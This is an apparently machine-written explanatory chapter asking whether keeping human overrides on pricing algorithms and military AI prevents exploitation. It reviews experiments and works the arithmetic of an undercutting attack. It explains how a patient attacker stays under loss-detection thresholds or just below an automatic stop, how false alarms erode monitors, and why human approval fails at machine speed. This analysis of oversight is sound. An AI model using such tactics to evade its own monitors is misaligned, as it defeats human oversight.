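A convincing test would need opponents who are trying to win and can study what they face. Researchers could have them play against a fixed rule, the same rule with a person free to depart from it, and the same rule with random departures as frequent as the person's. The opponents should get the same records and practice time, and some should be able to train on other people's decisions first.

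If opponents earned less against the person than against the random version, human judgement would have added protection that randomness alone did not. The researchers could then give the program the same information as the person. If the difference disappeared, the owner would need better inputs for the program rather than a human decision-maker. If the difference remained even after opponents had studied the person for a long time, that would be good evidence that human discretion provides protection the software did not.

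## Does keeping human discretion prevent exploitation?

Human discretion can interrupt an attack that would keep working against a fixed program, but only if someone notices the attack in time and responds better than the program would have. When researchers let people override pricing programs, the overrides lowered profits about as often as they raised them.

### The same algorithm with and without an override

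Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, compared full delegation with delegation with an override. They had 300 people play in pairs as competing shops with no costs. In each round, both shops chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Sixty simulated customers bought from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices were equal, and none would pay more than 4. If both shops charged 4, each earned 4 × 30 = 120 a round. Each game had a 95% chance of continuing after every round, and everyone played five games, changing partners after each one.

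A third of the participants always set their own prices. Another third could let an algorithm set all their prices for a game, with no way to intervene until the next game. The rest could have the algorithm recommend prices, which they could change in any round.

The algorithm was a Q-learning program that had finished training, so its pricing rule no longer changed. It started at 4 and stayed there as long as both shops charged 4. If the competitor charged anything else, the algorithm dropped to 1 and returned to 4 only after a round in which both shops charged 1.

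A competitor who charges 3 while the algorithm charges 4 gets all the customers and earns 180. If both shops then charge 1, each earns 30 in the next round. With d as the chance that the game continues, charging 4 in both rounds is at least as profitable as undercutting if

120 + 120d ≥ 180 + 30d

This simplifies to 90d ≥ 60, or d ≥ 2/3. In the experiment d was 0.95, so undercutting wasn't profitable. Someone who repeated this two-round cycle would average 105 a round instead of 120.

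The algorithm's owner would lose far more, earning nothing in the first round and 30 in the second, an average of 15 instead of 120. An opponent who only wants profit therefore has no reason to attack this algorithm, but one who wants to beat its owner can do so by giving up 15 a round.

### What people did with it

On average, 53% of participants used the algorithm when they had to delegate fully, and 82% used it when they could override it. Both rates fell as people gained experience. Use ranged from 45% to 86% across games and conditions.

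The table shows the average price that customers paid.

| | First game | Fifth game |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm available | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| Full delegation available | 3.16 | 2.72 |
| Recommendations with an override | 2.09 | 2.22 |

People without an algorithm gradually learned to keep prices high. By the fifth game, prices were lower wherever the algorithm was available, and lowest where people could override it.

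When both participants delegated fully, they earned 120 a round. In 44 of the 127 markets where only one did, the person who had kept control used the undercutting cycle. The delegators in those 44 markets averaged 21 a round, compared with 90 in the rest. The undercutters had practised against the algorithm and had read that it was designed not to be exploitable, so Normann and colleagues think these participants cared more about outdoing their opponent than about their own profit.

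Even when neither person delegated, pairs earned only 50 a round. One possible reason is that people who kept control often began by testing whether they were facing the algorithm, which made it harder to cooperate afterwards.

The overrides caused a different problem by prolonging price wars. Pairs who both took the algorithm's advice, but could depart from it, earned 69 a round instead of 120. After a price cut, the algorithm recommended charging 1 and didn't recommend 4 again until both shops had charged 1. Participants charged more than 1 between 32% and 43% of the time, perhaps to try to end the price war. This delayed the return to 4. The algorithm recommended the low price for an average of 1.9 rounds at a time, when one round would usually have been enough, and sometimes for as many as 21.

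Overrides made it harder for participants to tell whether their opponent had used the algorithm. After each game, participants estimated the chance that their opponent had used it. Under full delegation, the average estimate was 81% when the opponent had used the algorithm and 38% when the opponent had not. With overrides, the averages were 59% and 46%.

This extra unpredictability hardly raised the profits of the people using the algorithm. When their opponent didn't use it, they earned 61 a round if they could override it and 57 if they couldn't. The opponent earned 61 with the override and 95 without it. Different people chose to use the algorithm in the two versions, so the override may not explain all of that difference. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that discretion can deprive an opponent of an advantage without doing much for the person who exercises it.

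This game also favours predictable players, because both shops earn most when each can count on the other to charge 4. Keeping an opponent uncertain would have helped more in matching pennies.

### When undercutting does pay

Werner (2022), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, had already tested the same kind of algorithm in markets where participants couldn't choose whether to use it. Two copies of the algorithm kept prices close to 4, well above the prices two people reached. A person paired with an algorithm did about as well as two people.

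Werner also put one person in a market with two copies of the algorithm. If all three shops charge 4, each sells to 20 customers and earns 80 a round. If the person charges 3 and everyone charges 1 in the next round, the person earns 180 and then 20, an average of 100. Undercutting would be unprofitable only if

80 + 80d ≥ 180 + 20d

which requires d to be at least 5/3. Since a probability can't exceed 1, undercutting always pays. The two delegating shops average 10 a round instead of 80.

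The algorithm follows almost the same rule in both markets, so an owner who tested it against one competitor could have wrongly concluded that it was safe against two.

The people in the experiment didn't respond much to this difference. Werner estimates that 29% of them used the undercutting cycle in the last game, both in the market where it lost money and in the one where it made money. In the three-shop market, another 22% always charged 1, which earns an average of only 40 a round. These estimates are rough because they come from 32 people in the first market and 21 in the second. They suggest that human opponents may make unprofitable attacks on a policy and overlook profitable ones. A program that searched for the best response would be less likely to make either mistake.

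### Discretion as correction

A person can protect a policy by noticing a strange loss and changing the rule, without having to be unpredictable. In the two-shop market, someone watching the undercutting cycle would see the competitor charge 3, then 1, then 3 again. That person could charge 2 the next time the competitor was due to charge 3, and earn 120 in that round instead of nothing. The algorithm never does this, because its rule uses only the previous round's prices.

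Even if the competitor knows that the owner will step in after three cycles, it can attack for only three cycles. A predictable correction still limits the damage. Timber Hill's staff eventually corrected its program, and Waymo's engineers redesigned cars that had been too passive.

Evidence from companies suggests that people's corrections vary widely in quality. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) studied Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer. An algorithm sets its discounts, but managers who follow fashion trends can override it to lower a price. Their overrides covered about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

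In an experiment with 32,000 products, Huelden and colleagues blocked overrides that the company's software predicted would do badly, and profits rose. In a second experiment, with about 650,000 products, they blocked all overrides. Revenue fell, but profits didn't change significantly. Overrides that the software predicted would do well did increase profits. One weakness was that managers proposed the same discount in every country, although demand differed.

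*Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions* found a similar mixture at a company that sells aluminium to other businesses. The study modelled each salesperson's pricing habits and showed them the model's recommendations for their quotes. Profits on those quotes rose by 11%, apparently because the model applied the person's own policy more consistently. But salespeople did better than the model on unusual or complex quotes.

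An attack is likely to be an unusual case, which is a reason to keep a person available. But neither company faced an opponent who had studied its policy, so these results show that people can improve on a program's decisions but don't show that they can recognise an attack.

### Is there time to step in?

In one of the simulated markets described earlier, an attacker needed 1,451 price changes to learn enough about a pricing program to steer it. How long that takes depends on how often prices change. Suppose the owner reviews the program and changes its rule after 30 days.

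| Time between price changes | Time the attacker needs | Time left to profit before the review |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | About 60 days | None |
| Five minutes | About 5 days | About 25 days |
| One minute | About 1 day | About 29 days |

The monthly review interrupts the slowest attacker halfway through, but almost entirely misses the fastest, who can start again on the new rule the next day. The review also has to change how the program responds to the prices the attacker has been testing. Otherwise, the attacker's records remain useful.

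Changing the rule on a fixed schedule requires little human discretion, since software could install a different one every month. A person may do better by stepping in as soon as losses look suspicious, but small losses are hard to tell from bad luck.

Suppose a shop's daily profit normally varies with a standard deviation of $100, and the manager acts when the average loss reaches two standard errors. A loss of $200 a day reaches that threshold after one day, a loss of $50 a day after 16 days and $800 in total, and a loss of $10 a day after 400 days and $4,000 in total. A patient attacker can therefore take more in total than a greedy one. To catch the patient attacker sooner, the manager has to look for odd patterns in the program's decisions instead of waiting for a clear drop in profit.

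### Letting software pull the plug

Software can also stop a program, and can do so within seconds. The shop could pause its pricing program automatically whenever the day's losses reach $300. Zalando's algorithm already has similar limits, including a maximum discount and a maximum week-to-week price change.

An automatic stop is also predictable, so an attacker who discovers the $300 limit can take $290 a day. A rival might trigger the stop deliberately to keep the shop from adjusting its prices on the busiest day of the year. A person who investigates the pause may be able to distinguish an attack from an ordinary rush of customers, and the stop limits what the shop can lose in the meantime.

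Software can supervise people, too. Zalando's first experiment did this by using predictions to block managers' least promising overrides.

### How overrides fail

People may be slow to act even when they know what to do. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* studied hotel managers who received suggested room prices from an algorithm. In the paper's model, changing a price takes managers some effort, so they would skip some changes that the algorithm would make. The algorithm distorts its recommendations to allow for this, and the managers choose worse prices as a result.

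False alarms can wear a supervisor down. Suppose a program makes 10,000 ordinary decisions a day and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of them. Checking 100 alarms at three minutes each takes five hours. If an attack triggers two more alarms, a tired supervisor may dismiss them with the rest. An attacker could also set off false alarms on purpose until the staff make the monitor less sensitive.

Supervisors with too much to check may approve decisions in bulk. At Zalando, pricing managers review the overrides that other managers propose, sometimes in batches of thousands of products. They check whether the overall discount fits the country's targets, without considering each price. That may be enough to control the budget, but they could easily miss a problem with one product.

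Some supervisors can't judge what they are approving, so they add delay but little protection. The Cipher Brief's *The limits of human oversight at machine speed*, an opinion piece, cites a 2025 ProPublica report about Microsoft's maintenance of US government computer systems. To comply with limits on foreign access, Microsoft had "digital escorts" in the United States enter code changes for engineers in China. The escorts were less skilled than the engineers and often didn't understand the changes.

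An override also gives an attacker someone to trick, as with the false phone call to the kettle shop's manager. If the manager can override the program's minimum price, a rival may be able to talk the manager into doing so.

Finally, an override can affect later decisions. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026) describes research on programs that learn from sales. When a manager changes a price, the program receives data on how customers respond to the manager's price instead of its own. A bad override can therefore skew the program's decisions after the manager has stopped intervening, although a good one could improve them.

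### The military case for judgement

A similar dispute exists in the military. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that AI will make people more important in war. They define prediction as filling in missing information, such as whether a vehicle in a photograph is a tank, and judgement as deciding what matters, such as whether destroying the tank is worth the risk to people nearby. Because AI makes prediction easier, they expect armies to use more of it and face more decisions that call for judgement.

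Their earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), compares this to bread and butter, where cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. It predicts that automation will work well in logistics, where data are plentiful and goals are clear. Strategy and command are harder to automate because information is unreliable and people disagree about the goals.

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a clever enemy to change the problem once a system becomes good at solving it, so an army needs someone who can recognise that the old solution no longer works. The enemy might use tactics missing from the system's training data, feed it false information or present it with targets that are morally difficult to attack. KataGo's opponents did something similar within the rules of Go by creating positions it had rarely encountered.

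Goldfarb and Lindsay also see a drawback, because an army that depends on its people's judgement gives its enemies more reason to attack that judgement, for instance by spreading disinformation or stirring up disputes between allies. Keeping people in charge therefore mostly changes where an enemy will look for a weakness.

Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, applies the argument to recent wars. Both sides in Ukraine have used drones in a long war of attrition, so better automation has not brought a quick victory. Lindsay also cites evidence that militants attacked by drones tend to commit more terrorist attacks against civilians. They can't hurt the drones' operators, so they attack civilians instead. Better control of the drones would not have prevented that response, but a commander deciding whether to use them could have taken it into account.

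### The military case for speed

Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, reply in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* that human approval will not work in fast, intense wars because large numbers of sensors and drones will produce decisions faster than people can consider them. They expect officers to approve decisions in bundles, defer to the machine or change its settings without permission. They quote an Israeli officer who used Lavender, an AI system for selecting targets in Gaza. The officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added value as a human".

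The Cipher Brief argues for speed using figures from cybersecurity. According to an industry tracker, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack on it fell below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. A defender who waits for a weekly meeting to approve repairs will often be too late.

US policy has moved towards speed. In the January memo setting out the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a presidential memorandum signed in June as a shift from cautious governance to rapid adoption. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported in December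 that officials were working to establish the command, which Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

An army can adopt AI quickly and still leave decisions to people. It could buy new systems within months and give commanders an hour to consider each strike. Critics worry that it won't, and at a Washington hearing in September, some warned that AI may select targets faster than people can check them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). War on the Rocks (2026) proposes that military doctrine require systems to present alternative targets and competing explanations at certain points, even if this slows them down.

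The two sides are partly discussing different decisions. Speed matters most when the choice is simple and delay is fatal, as when a ship has seconds to shoot down a missile, but judgement matters more if the enemy can change what the right choice is. Hill and Gerras argue convincingly that a person with 20 seconds can't supply much judgement. But removing that person doesn't make the system better at spotting deception. If an enemy has learned how a system selects targets and can steer it towards the wrong ones, the army needs a slower check, perhaps before the system is used again the next day.

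### When a restrained rival can profit

When one firm delegates every decision to a program, a rival that keeps people in charge can profit from this only if attacking the program earns more than cooperating with it, after allowing for the program's response. In Werner's three-shop market, attacking earns 100 and cooperating earns 80. Cooperating earns more in the two-shop market, where participants who kept control averaged 95 a round against a delegator's 57 but could have earned 120 by cooperating.

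An attack that loses money each round may still pay if it drives the delegator out of business. In the two-shop market, the undercutter gives up 15 a round, or 300 in total if the other shop closes after 20 rounds. The survivor can then charge all 60 customers 4 and earn 240 a round. That is 120 more than before the attack, so it recovers the 300 within three rounds. This works only if the other shop's owner would rather close than switch off the program.

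The rival also has to be fast enough. A manager who sets prices once a week can't carry out an attack that requires a new price every minute. A rival facing a fast program would probably need its own program to learn the rule and exploit it, while people decided when to start, when to stop and what to try next. Even if software made every move on both sides, the rival's advantage would come from being able to change its plan when the delegating firm could not.
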